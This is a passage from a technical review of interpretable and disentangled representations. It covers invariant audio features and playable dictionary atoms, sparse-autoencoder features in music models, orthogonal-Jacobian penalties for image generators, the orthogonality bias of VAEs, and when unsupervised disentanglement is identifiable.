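| (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3, 2 − i, 1, 2 + i | 3, 2.24, 1, 2.24 |

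The signal (0, 1, 2, 0) is (1, 2, 0, 0) shifted by one place, so the two have the same Fourier magnitudes. The signal (2, 1, 0, 0) also has these magnitudes, although no shift turns (1, 2, 0, 0) into it. It is a shifted copy of (1, 2, 0, 0) played backwards, and reversing a recording doesn't change its Fourier magnitudes. The magnitudes are therefore the same for a soft click followed by a loud one as for a loud click followed by a soft one. More generally, a shift changes the phases of all the coefficients in a coordinated way, but the magnitudes stay the same under any change of phase. The magnitudes and phases together determine the signal exactly.

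Lattner and colleagues learned W from examples, using a network they call a complex autoencoder. Each training example is a pair, x and ψ(x). The network computes magnitudes and phases for both, then reconstructs each input from its own phases and the other's magnitudes. A difference between the magnitudes makes the reconstruction worse, so the reconstruction error acts as an invariance penalty. The loss has no orthogonality term and does not force W to be exactly unitary.

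For music, they used spectrograms whose frequencies are spaced like musical notes, so transposing a melody to another key moves the whole pattern along the frequency axis, except for notes that fall off the edge. They trained the network on 100 piano pieces, with transpositions of up to an octave in either direction. For one of their two music tasks, they also used shifts in time and described excerpts of 3,840 numbers with 256 complex basis functions.

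That task was to find repeated themes, including transposed ones, in recordings of five classical pieces. On the benchmark's summary measure, the complex autoencoder scored 52.2, against 51.6 for the best earlier method. It scored lower than earlier methods on several component measures, and the benchmark has only five pieces, so this is at most a small improvement.

The other task was to align a performance with its score, which the researchers first converted into synthetic audio. The table gives the percentage of musical events that each method placed within 50 milliseconds of the correct time. Chroma features record the strength of each of the 12 pitch classes. The gated autoencoder is an earlier network that learns the relation between successive moments. The last column averages the results over scores in 12 transpositions.

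| Music | Chroma | Gated autoencoder | Complex autoencoder | Complex autoencoder, transposed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopin, Ballade | 64 | 83 | 84 | 84 |
| Chopin, Etude | 71 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| Mozart, sonatas | 85 | 90 | 91 | 92 |
| Rachmaninoff, Prelude | 55 | 63 | 74 | 70 |
| Beethoven, Symphony No. 3 | 52 | 47 | 59 | 56 |
| Mahler, Symphony No. 4 | 27 | 25 | 29 | 27 |

Transposing the scores made little difference, which is good evidence that the features are invariant to key. They also worked for orchestral music, even though the network was trained only on piano music. They were not invariant to tempo, which was not among the training transformations. When Lattner and colleagues sped up the score of the Beethoven symphony by a third, the share of events within 50 milliseconds fell from 59% to 33%.

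These tasks require matching passages, and a feature can help with this without meaning anything to a listener. The magnitude of one basis function gives the strength of a pattern regardless of where it occurs in the excerpt, but the researchers did not test whether people could recognise the patterns.

### Shifting the atoms instead

A dictionary can also handle shifts without invariant features, by including every shifted copy of each atom. *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (Soh, 2020) gives a general method for this. A dictionary is *group invariant* if applying any of the chosen transformations to an atom gives an atom in the dictionary. The method stores only a few atoms, called generators, and produces the rest by transforming them. If the transformations are circular shifts, this is convolutional dictionary learning, which engineers already used for audio.

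The individual activations in such a dictionary are not invariant, because a bark that starts later activates a later copy of the bark atom. But all the copies share the same generator, so the code shows both what the sound is and when it occurs, much as an equivariant code for a cup shows its size and tilt.

To find the generators a₁, …, a_q, the method minimises

Σᵢ (½‖yᵢ − Σⱼ Zᵢⱼaⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Zᵢⱼ‖).

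Each yᵢ is a data point, and each matrix Zᵢⱼ is a weighted sum of transformations, such as 3 times a shift by two places plus 1 times a shift by seven. The norm ‖Zᵢⱼ‖ is the smallest total weight that can produce the matrix, which is 4 in this example if no other combination has a smaller total weight. It works like an ordinary sparsity penalty, but it can also be used when there are infinitely many transformations, such as shifts by any fraction of a sample.

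Soh tested whether the method could recover a known dictionary. He drew three random generators of length 30, so the true dictionary had 90 atoms, and made each signal by adding five of these atoms with random weights. The error is the average squared distance from each true generator to the nearest learned atom.

| Method | Training signals | Numbers to learn | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|
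| Shift-invariant dictionary | 1,000 | 90 | about 0.05 |
| Ordinary dictionary | 1,000 | 2,700 | about 0.2 |
| Ordinary dictionary | 10,000 | 2,700 | about 0.1 |

If the learned atoms have length one, as the true ones do, an error of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees and an error of 0.2 to about 26 degrees. The shift-invariant method did better from all ten random starting points, even with a tenth of the data. However, it was given the correct symmetry and number of generators, which nobody knows in advance for real recordings. Soh's only real data were heartbeat measurements, and the generators learned from them looked like heartbeat spikes.

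A penalty on overlap between all atoms works poorly for shift-invariant dictionaries. The atom (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and its shifted copy (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) have an inner product of 0.5, although both represent the same sound. The shifted copies of an atom are all orthogonal to one another only if its Fourier magnitudes are all equal, which is true of a click but not even approximately true of a musical note. Requiring every copy of one generator to be orthogonal to every copy of another is also very strict, because the two must then have no frequency in common. The flute and the cello would violate this requirement whenever their overtones coincide.

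### An interpreter that people can listen to

The group that developed FLINT used playable atoms to explain audio classifiers. Parekh and colleagues started from a trained classifier and learned a non-negative dictionary W from its training sounds. A second network, the interpreter, takes the outputs of the classifier's last three convolutional blocks and converts them into activations H for these atoms. Its loss is

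L = L_fidelity + α‖X − WH‖² + β‖H‖₁,

where the three terms do the same work as FLINT's output fidelity, input fidelity and sparsity terms, except that the fixed atoms in W take the place of FLINT's decoder. There is no orthogonality or invariance penalty.

The interpreter summarises each atom's activations over time as one number and calculates a relevance score from it, as in FLINT. To explain a decision, it selects the atoms whose relevance is above a threshold and plays their part of the recording. If a home alarm system reported a break-in, for example, the explanation might be the sound of breaking glass without the television in the background.

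The interpreter handles overlap and timing differently. To describe recordings of New York streets, the researchers first learned ten atoms from clips that contained only background noise. They kept these fixed while learning ten more for each of eight classes, so that the class atoms would not have to represent the noise. This reduced the number of noisy atoms but did not eliminate them. Rida and colleagues had used a penalty to discourage classes from sharing sounds, whereas here a separate set of atoms represents the shared sounds. To handle timing, one version of the interpreter summarises an atom's activations by their maximum, which stays the same if a sound starts later and its activations move with it.

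On ESC-50, a set of 2,000 environmental sounds in 50 classes, the main version of the interpreter agreed with the classifier on 65.7% of clips, compared with 73.5% for FLINT, whose attributes cannot be played as audio. Using the maximum over time raised the interpreter's agreement to 73.3%. On the street recordings and a collection of music, the main version matched the classifier better than FLINT did.

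Parekh and colleagues tested whether the selected atoms mattered to the classifier by removing them from the recording and running the classifier again. Removing all atoms with relevance above 0.1 lowered the probability of the predicted class by a median of 0.113, while removing the same number of other atoms had almost no effect. But with a threshold of 0.5, which gives shorter explanations, the drop was only 0.012. So the shorter explanations, though easier for a listener to follow, account for little of the classifier's confidence. Removing atoms can also leave artefacts in the sound that affect the result.

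In a listening test with the street recordings, fifteen people each heard ten clips, together with the predicted class and two explanations. One explanation came from the interpreter and the other from SLIME, an older method that cuts a recording into blocks of time or frequency. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the part of the clip that belonged to the class. They preferred the interpreter for music (p < 0.005) and dogs (p < 0.05), and SLIME for machinery impacts (p < 0.05). They also favored the interpreter for alert signals, but that result did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.1). There was no clear preference for the other classes. The p-values come from *Listen to Interpret* (2022), an earlier version of the work.

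The test used only clips in which the predicted class was correct and audible, so it does not show whether the explanations help people understand the classifier's mistakes. The earlier paper warns that an explanation can be easy to understand without being faithful to the classifier.

The researchers also trained a version in which the interpreter makes the final prediction, so that the decision is actually based on its atoms. This version reached 70.1% accuracy on ESC-50, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary classifier. A linear classifier that used activations computed directly from the recordings, without a deep network, reached only 39.4%.

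### Learned features in recent audio models

Since 2025, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to look for audio features inside large pretrained models. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) applies them to models that generate music, with only reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty in the loss. The atoms are directions in a model's activation space, so a person can't listen to them like the spectra that NMF learns, and researchers need another way to find out what they mean.

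One way to interpret the features is to relate them to measurable properties of sound. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits linear maps from the features to pitch, loudness and a simple measure of timbre, partly because audio models could not yet describe what a feature responds to as well as language models can for text. *AR&D* (2026) nevertheless uses automatic descriptions for the features of a language model that accepts audio. It collects the clips that best represent each feature, captions them, and summarises the captions as a name for the feature.

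Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, brought transformations back into training. They argue that many musical concepts make sense only in relation to others. For example, transposing a C major chord up a semitone gives C♯ major, and twelve such steps lead back to C major. They call such a series an *orbit*, and their method looks for orbits among a model's features.

The method uses three versions of each recording, each a semitone higher than the last, and trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each version. At every moment, the three autoencoders have to use features with the same index numbers. If feature 7 represents C major in one autoencoder, this encourages feature 7 in the next to represent C♯ major. After training, atom 7 from the higher autoencoder is matched to the most similar atom in the lower one. If that is atom 30, feature 30 is the successor of feature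 7, one semitone up. In practice, the middle autoencoder is the reference and is compared with both neighbours. Following the successors traces out the orbit.

In two pretrained music models, the method produced rings of twelve features for major chords and for minor chords, and long chains that followed the melody. Another ring of twelve tracked the key. In a song in B♭ major, one of its features was active when the chord was built on E♭, the fourth note of the scale. In minor keys, the ring tended to follow the related major key. The method finds rings without labels, and once a person has identified one or a few features in a ring, the order gives the meaning of the others. However, Lin and Xia note that sharing index numbers makes the autoencoders more likely to line up but does not guarantee it, and they give examples of failures.

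A ring represents both the information an invariant feature would keep and the information it would discard. If the ring is accurate, the sum of its twelve features measures how strongly a major chord is present in any key, and the active feature identifies the chord's root.

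## Image generators whose latent variables change the picture in orthogonal directions

A person can find out what a latent variable in an image generator does by changing it and looking at the picture. This is easiest if each variable changes one thing, such as an object's position or its colour. Several researchers have tried to encourage this by making the variables' effects on the output orthogonal.

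### The effect of one latent variable

Let G be a generator that turns latent variables z = (z₁, …, zₘ) into a picture G(z). If z₁ increases slightly while the others stay fixed, some pixels get brighter and others darker. The first column of the Jacobian of G lists each pixel's rate of change with respect to z₁. Since the column has one entry per pixel, we can view it as a picture too, with grey for pixels that stay the same.

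Suppose the picture is a single row of pixels showing a white bar on a black background. The bar's left edge lies partway through one pixel and its right edge partway through another, so small changes to the bar affect only these two pixels. The table gives the Jacobian entries for four possible latent variables.

| What the latent variable does | Left-edge pixel | Right-edge pixel |
|---|---|---|
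| Moves the bar to the right | −1 | 1 |
| Widens the bar on both sides | 1 | 1 |
| Moves only the left edge to the right | −1 | 0 |
| Moves only the right edge to the right | 0 | 1 |

Moving and widening the bar change the same two pixels, but they are orthogonal because −1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0. Moving the whole bar and moving only its right edge have an inner product of 1, so they are not orthogonal. A generator with this second pair of variables could still draw every position and width, but a user would have to adjust both variables to widen the bar without shifting its centre.

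### A penalty on overlapping effects

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, added a penalty on this overlap to generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder. The penalty on the generator is

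P = Σ ⟨jᵢ, jⱼ⟩², summed over all pairs of different latent variables,

where jᵢ is column i of the Jacobian. Wei and colleagues computed it for several of the generator's hidden layers and added the results, so their columns hold changes in activations rather than in pixels.

Computing every column at each training step would be slow, so they estimated the penalty in four steps:

1. Draw a random list v of m numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1.
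2. Run the generator at z and at z + 0.1v, and divide the difference between the outputs by 0.1. The result is approximately Jv, the sum of the columns with random signs.
3. Compute the squared length of this sum.
4. Repeat with other random lists and take the variance of the squared lengths.

With two latent variables, the squared length is ‖j₁‖² + ‖j₂‖² plus or minus 2⟨j₁, j₂⟩, depending on whether the two random signs agree. If the columns are orthogonal, the squared length is the same in both cases, so its variance is zero. For moving and widening the bar, the sum of the columns is (0, 2) and their difference is (−2, 0), both with squared length 4. For moving the bar and moving its right edge, the sum is (−1, 2) and the difference is (−1, 0), so the squared lengths are 5 and 1 and their variance is 4. In general, the variance is four times P, so reducing one reduces the other.

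With two random lists, this takes three runs of the generator, no matter how many latent variables it has. The estimate is right on average but noisy. In the last example, two random lists give an estimate of 8 half the time and 0 the other half.

A latent variable with no effect has a column of zeros, which is orthogonal to every other column, so the penalty tends to deactivate unnecessary variables. This is useful because nobody knows in advance how many factors of variation a real dataset has. Deactivating every variable would also make the penalty zero, but the generator would then produce the same picture every time, which the second network would easily recognise.

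### SeFa and the Hessian Penalty

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, obtained orthogonal effects from a finished generator without any training. The first layer of a typical GAN computes y = Az + b, so moving z a distance α in the direction n changes y by αAn, whatever the picture. Their method, SeFa, looks for the unit-length directions that change y most. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, and their effects on the first layer are orthogonal:

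(Anᵢ)ᵀ(Anⱼ) = nᵢᵀAᵀAnⱼ = λⱼnᵢᵀnⱼ = 0,

where λⱼ is the eigenvalue of nⱼ. The calculation takes less than a second. As Wei and colleagues point out, SeFa's directions bring their penalty to exactly zero for the first layer, but later layers can make the effects overlap again.

*OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately PCA on the generator's weights. Like PCA, it ranks directions by the size of the change they produce, so it can miss a small change that matters to people. In a face generator, Shen and Zhou could not find a direction for glasses. The closest one raised an attribute predictor's score for glasses by 0.09, while changing the scores for gender by 0.55 and age by 0.46. A method that used labels raised the glasses score by 0.24, but also changed the gender score by 0.37.

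Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, penalised second derivatives instead of inner products. The mixed derivative ∂²G/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ measures how much the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Their penalty adds up the squares of these derivatives for each output of a layer and takes the largest total. They estimated the penalty with the same kind of random lists.

The Hessian Penalty does not measure orthogonality. In a linear generator, G(z) = Az, all second derivatives are zero, so the penalty is zero even if two columns of A almost coincide. The penalty would not distinguish the flute and cello features from any rotation of them.

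Orthogonal effects can also have large mixed derivatives. Suppose the latent variables are the length r and the angle θ of a clock hand, and the output is the position of its tip, (r cos θ, r sin θ). Lengthening the hand moves the tip outwards and turning it moves the tip sideways, so the effects are orthogonal. But turning a long hand by one degree moves its tip further than turning a short hand by the same amount, so the mixed derivative is not zero. The Hessian Penalty therefore penalises a natural description of the hand. Wei and colleagues argue that their penalty also reduces the mixed derivatives indirectly, but it does not do so for the clock hand.

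The Hessian Penalty requires small mixed derivatives at every output separately. Wei and colleagues' penalty instead uses an inner product, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they do when the bar moves and widens. They expected this to help with factors such as shape, size and rotation, which change many of the same pixels.

### Results on shoes and simple scenes

Wei and colleagues compared the methods on ProGAN, a generator from 2018, using pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. The Edges+Shoes dataset mixes 50,000 photographs of shoes with 50,000 outline drawings. CLEVR-Simple contains computer-generated pictures of one object that varies in colour, shape and two position coordinates. CLEVR-Complex pictures contain two objects and vary in ten factors. The generators had 12 latent variables, except in the CLEVR-U experiment, which used the CLEVR-Simple pictures with only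 three latent variables.

The *variation predictability* score (VP) is the accuracy, in percent, of a classifier that predicts which latent variable changed between two pictures that differ in only one. The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) measures picture quality by comparing a recognition network's activations on generated and real pictures, and lower is better. SeFa does not change the generator, so its FID is the same as without a penalty.

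| | Edges+Shoes | CLEVR-Simple | CLEVR-Complex | CLEVR-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP: no penalty | 15.5 | 27.2 | 25.5 | 40.2 |
| VP: SeFa | 24.1 | 58.4 | 30.9 | 42.0 |
| VP: Hessian Penalty | 28.6 | 71.3 | 42.9 | 79.2 |
| VP: orthogonal Jacobian | 32.3 | 76.9 | 48.8 | 90.7 |
| FID: no penalty | 10.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| FID: Hessian Penalty | 17.3 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 26.8 |
| FID: orthogonal Jacobian | 16.1 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 4.6 |

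The orthogonality penalty had the highest VP on all four datasets, exceeding the Hessian Penalty by 3.7 to 11.5 points, though the published table doesn't show the spread across training runs. It also made the pictures worse on all four, nearly doubling the FID on CLEVR-Complex.

VP is higher when the variables' effects are easier to tell apart, even if one variable controls several concepts. The highest score in the table, 90.7, is for a generator in which one variable changed both shape and colour. Some mixing was unavoidable with three variables for four factors, but the score did not reflect it.

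Judging by the pictures themselves, the orthogonality penalty separated all four factors on CLEVR-Simple, although it split colour between two variables, each covering different colours. On CLEVR-Complex, the Hessian Penalty produced a variable that changed the colour of both objects at once, while the orthogonality penalty gave the left object's colour its own variable. The Hessian Penalty did well when there was little to separate. On pictures of a cube that moved along one line, Peebles and colleagues found that it deactivated all but one of the 12 variables.

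The choice of layers made a large difference. Peebles and colleagues found that applying the Hessian Penalty only to early layers let the generator sharply reduce the penalty without visibly separating the factors. Wei and colleagues varied the layers on dSprites, a set of images of simple white figures that differ in shape, size, rotation and position. The VP was 30.9 without a penalty, 47.6 with the orthogonality penalty on the first layer alone, 35.0 with it on the fifth layer alone, and 54.7 with it on the first four layers together. The fifth layer, which is closest to the pixels, helped least of the single layers they tried. SeFa scored 48.6.

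Both groups also applied their penalties to BigGAN, a larger generator of photographs, by keeping its weights fixed and learning directions in its latent space. The two penalties produced almost the same directions for turning a dog's head and for squashing its nose, with cosine similarities of 0.99. Wei and colleagues suggest that the trained generator may limit what such a search can find. Their direction for zooming was cleaner than the Hessian Penalty's, which also rotated the dog.

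### Why variational autoencoders favour orthogonal effects

A variational autoencoder (VAE) tends towards orthogonal columns even though nobody designed its loss to produce them. Its encoder maps a picture to a mean and an amount of Gaussian noise for each latent variable. The decoder, which acts as the generator, reconstructs the picture from a code sampled at random from this distribution. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a term that penalizes using very little noise. A β-VAE multiplies this term by a number β.

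Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, explained how the noise favours certain axes. With two latent variables and noise variances s₁ and s₂, the noise adds an average squared error of

‖j₁‖²s₁ + ‖j₂‖²s₂.

The error has no cross term because the encoder adds noise to each variable independently. The KL term in effect fixes the product s₁s₂. If that product is 1, the error is smallest when the variable with the larger effect gets less noise, and the minimum is 2‖j₁‖‖j₂‖.

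The remaining choice is the rotation of the latent axes. Rotating them changes the decoder's two columns, j₁ and j₂, but not the area of the parallelogram they span, which is ‖j₁‖‖j₂‖ times the sine of the angle between them. The product of the lengths is therefore smallest when the columns are perpendicular. The table starts from Rolínek and colleagues' example, a decoder with the columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1).

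| Latent axes | Angle between the columns | Squared lengths | Smallest error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 109° | 50 and 3 | 24.5 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 26° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 52.4 |
| Rotated until the columns are orthogonal | 90° | 50.3 and 2.7 | 23.2 |

All three versions rebuild pictures equally well without noise. With noise, the skewed version in the second row has more than twice the error of the others. If the encoder could correlate the noise across variables, it could tilt the cloud to suit any axes, and all three rows would have the same loss. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers chose independent noise for convenience, which is why they put "by accident" in their title.

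Their argument treats the decoder as linear around each picture. It also assumes that each latent variable is either precise or pure noise, which was a good approximation for more than 90% of training on all five of their datasets.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, proved a version for nonlinear decoders. As the noise in the decoder's output approaches zero, the quantity that a VAE maximises approaches the log-likelihood of the data minus

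Σᵢ log ‖jᵢ‖ − log |det J|.

This is the logarithm of a ratio, the product of the columns' lengths divided by the volume they span. It is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. Unlike the sum of squared inner products, it does not fall when a column shrinks, because the column's length and the volume shrink by the same factor.

The proof assumes a very flexible encoder and as many latent variables as pixels, which real image models don't have. Reizinger and colleagues also trained a VAE on pictures of simple shapes that varied in position, size and colour. In the best model, the correlations between latent variables and true factors ranged from 0.93 to 0.996, and during training they rose as the penalty fell. The researchers left out two of the factors that are hardest to separate, shape because it is discrete and rotation because a symmetrical shape looks the same at several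 angles.

### Removing the independent noise

If independent noise is what aligns the axes, allowing other kinds of noise should make disentanglement worse. Three common scores measure this on datasets with known factors:

- **Mutual information gap (MIG).** For each factor, this score finds the two latent variables that carry the most information about it. The gap between them, divided by the factor's entropy, is high if one variable carries the factor alone.
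- **DCI disentanglement.** This score comes from models that predict each factor from the latent variables. A variable scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. With two factors, a variable whose importance is split 90 to 10 scores 0.53, and one split 75 to 25 scores 0.19.
- **FactorVAE score.** One factor stays fixed while the others vary. The score is the accuracy with which the least-varying latent variable predicts which factor was fixed.

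Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder add correlated noise to the latent variables. On dSprites, a disentanglement score adapted from MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12. The distance of the decoder's Jacobian from having orthogonal columns rose from 0.76 to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a decoder with random weights.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, made a more drastic change by replacing the Gaussian noise of a β-VAE with a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution through invertible steps. This let the distribution of codes take almost any form. The table gives averages and spreads over ten random seeds. 3DShapes contains computer-generated pictures of an object in a coloured room.

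| | Independent Gaussian noise | Flexible noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes: DCI disentanglement | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| 3DShapes: MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| 3DShapes: FactorVAE score | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |
| dSprites: DCI disentanglement | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| dSprites: MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| dSprites: FactorVAE score | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |

All the averages fell, but the ordinary β-VAE varied so much between seeds that some of its runs on 3DShapes may have been no better than the flexible version. If the spreads are standard deviations, the drop in DCI is about 3.6 standard errors on 3DShapes and 2.8 on dSprites, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in the FactorVAE score on dSprites is only about 1.1 standard errors.

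It is less certain that the loss of orthogonality caused the drop. Simon and colleagues kept the architecture, training procedure and rest of the objective the same, but flexible noise can also change how much information the code contains, how many latent variables stay in use and how easily the network trains. Any of these changes could lower the scores. Rolínek and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because their noise remained Gaussian and they measured the decoder's columns directly.

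*Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* objects that most such scores require each factor to have a single axis, and proposes scores based on orthogonality instead. For example, a code that stores an object's tilt as a cosine and a sine would get a low MIG for tilt because two variables share the information, even if neither contained anything else.

### Orthogonality inside the code

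*Orthogonality-Enforced Latent Space in Autoencoders* (Cha and Thiyagalingam, 2023) builds orthogonality into the architecture of an autoencoder that uses no noise and trains only on reconstruction error. An earlier version of the work, *Disentangling Autoencoders (DAE)* (2022), describes a layer that replaces each latent variable zᵢ with the pair (cos zᵢ, sin zᵢ) before decoding. Changing one variable then moves only its own pair, so changes to different variables are always orthogonal within this larger code. However, the layer does not constrain the decoder, which can still turn these orthogonal movements into overlapping changes in the picture.

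Cha and Thiyagalingam report that their method works especially well when the features have different variances. *Learning disentangled latent representations facilitates discovery and design of functional materials* (2025) applied the method, with nine latent variables, to the light-absorption spectra of materials. The study found the resulting representation more interpretable than those from a β-VAE and from PCA.

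*Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025) tests penalties on the latent variables' activations. One pushes their correlation matrix towards the identity, which removes duplicate variables but does not compare the variables' effects on the output.

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps. Simon and colleagues point to two related methods from 2024. Chen and colleagues edited pictures along directions in a low-dimensional subspace of a trained diffusion model, which is closer to SeFa than to a training penalty. Po and colleagues combined separate customisations of one model by making the changes to its weights orthogonal, rather than the effects of latent variables. Simon and colleagues say that enforcing orthogonal columns efficiently in large models is an open problem. In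 their own experiments with an explicit penalty, they computed the full Jacobian, which was practical because their data had at most nine dimensions.

### What pixel overlap leaves out

The inner product of two pixel changes depends on which pixels change and by how much, not on what the changes mean to a person. Edits to separate regions share no pixels, so they are always orthogonal. If one latent variable controlled the left half of a smile and another controlled the right half, the penalty would be zero, although a person would want one variable for the whole smile.

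Two meaningful edits to the same region may not be orthogonal. Suppose a picture has four pixels, three of a face and one of the background. Turning up a lamp changes the pixels by (1, 1, 1, 1), and lightening the skin changes them by (1, 1, 1, 0). The inner product is 3 and the angle is 30 degrees, so this pair incurs a penalty. One orthogonal pair that can produce the same pictures is (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which change the brightness of the face and the background separately, but this pair has no variable for the lamp. Another pair keeps the lamp but replaces skin tone with (1, 1, 1, −3), which brightens the face while darkening the background.

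Wei and colleagues penalised hidden layers. This changes which edits overlap, because two edits to the same pixels may affect different activations in an early layer. But a hidden layer's activations are learned, so edits that are orthogonal there may not correspond to separate concepts either.

Even when the meaningful effects are orthogonal, other pairs of effects may be orthogonal too. In the bar example, moving and widening have the columns (−1, 1) and (1, 1), while moving the left edge and moving the right edge have the columns (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs are orthogonal, so the penalty is zero for each and doesn't favor position and width over the two edges. This happens because moving and widening change the pixels by equal amounts. If widening had twice the effect, with the column (2, 2), rotating the latent axes by 45 degrees would give columns proportional to (1, 3) and (3, 1),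 which are not orthogonal. Unequal effects can therefore determine the axes, just as unequal variances do in PCA.

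## When orthogonality is enough to recover the true factors

The bar in the last example can be described by its position and width or by its two edges, and the factors in each description have orthogonal effects. So orthogonality alone doesn't make the factors *identifiable*, meaning determined by the data up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Since 2021, several groups have worked out which further conditions make them identifiable. They were responding to a theorem that seemed to rule out learning disentangled representations without labels.

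### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that the data are positions of a ball on a square field, given by two coordinates x and y between 0 and 1, and that x and y are independent and uniform. The natural factors are x and y. A rival pair takes three steps to compute:

1. Replace each coordinate with the value at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian.
2. Rotate the resulting pair by 45 degrees.
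3. Convert each number back to its percentile.

For a ball at (0.9, 0.5), the first step gives (1.28, 0), the second (0.91, 0.91) and the third (0.82, 0.82). A ball at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), ends with the same values it started with. Moving the ball right from the centre therefore changes both rival factors. The rivals are also independent and uniform, because a standard Gaussian keeps its distribution when rotated. A generator that undoes the three steps puts the ball exactly where it was.

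Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that if z is a list of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each entry of f(z) depends on every factor in z. A method that has only the data, even an unlimited amount, can't distinguish a model with factors z from one with factors f(z). The representation it learns is therefore entangled with respect to z, f(z) or both.

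The result comes from nonlinear ICA, where Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar one in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains that for any two measurements x₁ and x₂, some function of both is independent of x₁. One such function is the percentile of x₂ among all data points with the same x₁. This percentile and the percentile of x₁ itself are two independent uniform factors, whatever process produced the data. The method, called the *Darmois construction*, leads to the absurd conclusion that the brightness of any single pixel could be one of the factors if independence is the only criterion.

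Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods based on variational autoencoders. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

But the theorem allows any generator. If G turns z into the data, the rival factors f(z) need a different generator, which first undoes f and then applies G. If there are grounds to assume that the true generator belongs to a limited class, we can reject the rival factors when their generator falls outside that class. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that real generators may have such structure, and concluded that learning needs assumptions that fit both the model and the data.

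Orthogonality is one such assumption. For the ball, the generator for x and y has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (0.82, 0.82), the rival's generator has the columns (0.47, −1.07) and (0.47, 1.07), which are about 133 degrees apart. Requiring orthogonal columns therefore excludes this rival.

### Restricting the generator

The table lists four restrictions and what researchers have proved about each when the factors are independent. The first three require orthogonal columns but differ in how they constrain the columns' lengths.

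| Restriction | Columns of the Jacobian | Can the data determine the factors? |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | Orthogonal, all of length 1 | Yes, if the factors are sufficiently non-Gaussian |
| Conformal map | Orthogonal, with equal lengths at each point | Yes, if at most one factor is Gaussian |
| Orthogonal columns | Orthogonal, of any length | Partly: some rivals are excluded |
| Constant volume | Any angles, with determinant 1 | No |

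*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) studies local isometries, where a small step of a given size in the factors always changes the data by the same amount. A white square moving over a black background is an example if position is measured in suitable units. A step to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, and horizontal and vertical steps change pixels at different edges.

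If two sets of factors both satisfy this condition for the same pictures, the map from one set to the other preserves all small distances, so it can only shift, rotate or reflect them. Linear ICA can resolve the rotation if the factors are non-Gaussian. Horan and colleagues therefore combined two older algorithms. The first uses small neighbourhoods of similar pictures to recover the factors up to a linear mixture, and the second is ICA.

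They tested the method on eight sets of 3,000 realistic pictures from an image generator, each with two varying factors. In one set, these were a cat's pose and fur colour. The recovered factors had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, against 0.39 for an autoencoder. The method succeeded on all eight sets, while the autoencoders did no better than PCA. However, the true factors in these sets were directions that PCA had found in the generator's latent space, so the test doesn't show that the method would recover factors people chose.

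Local isometry is also a demanding condition. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that if the data have as many dimensions as there are factors, a local isometry must be linear apart from a shift, so it adds nothing to linear ICA. If the data have more dimensions, they can curve, but only as a sheet of paper can curve without stretching. Horan and colleagues point out that an isometric description can approximate any smooth surface as closely as desired. But nothing guarantees that the factors in that description match the true ones up to rescaling and linear mixing.

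Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, dropped the condition on lengths. They started from a party at which several microphones record several speakers. The speakers choose where to stand without regard to the microphones or to each other, so their effects on the recordings should be unrelated. In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly orthogonal. Gresele and colleagues therefore expressed "unrelated" as orthogonality between the columns of the generator's Jacobian, and measured departures from it with the contrast

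C_IMA = the mean over the data of (Σᵢ log ‖jᵢ‖ − log |det J|).

This quantity is zero only when the columns are orthogonal, and Reizinger and colleagues later found that the loss of a variational autoencoder implicitly contains it. For the ball's rival factors at (0.82, 0.82), both columns have length 1.16 and the determinant is 1, so that point contributes 2 log 1.16, or 0.30.

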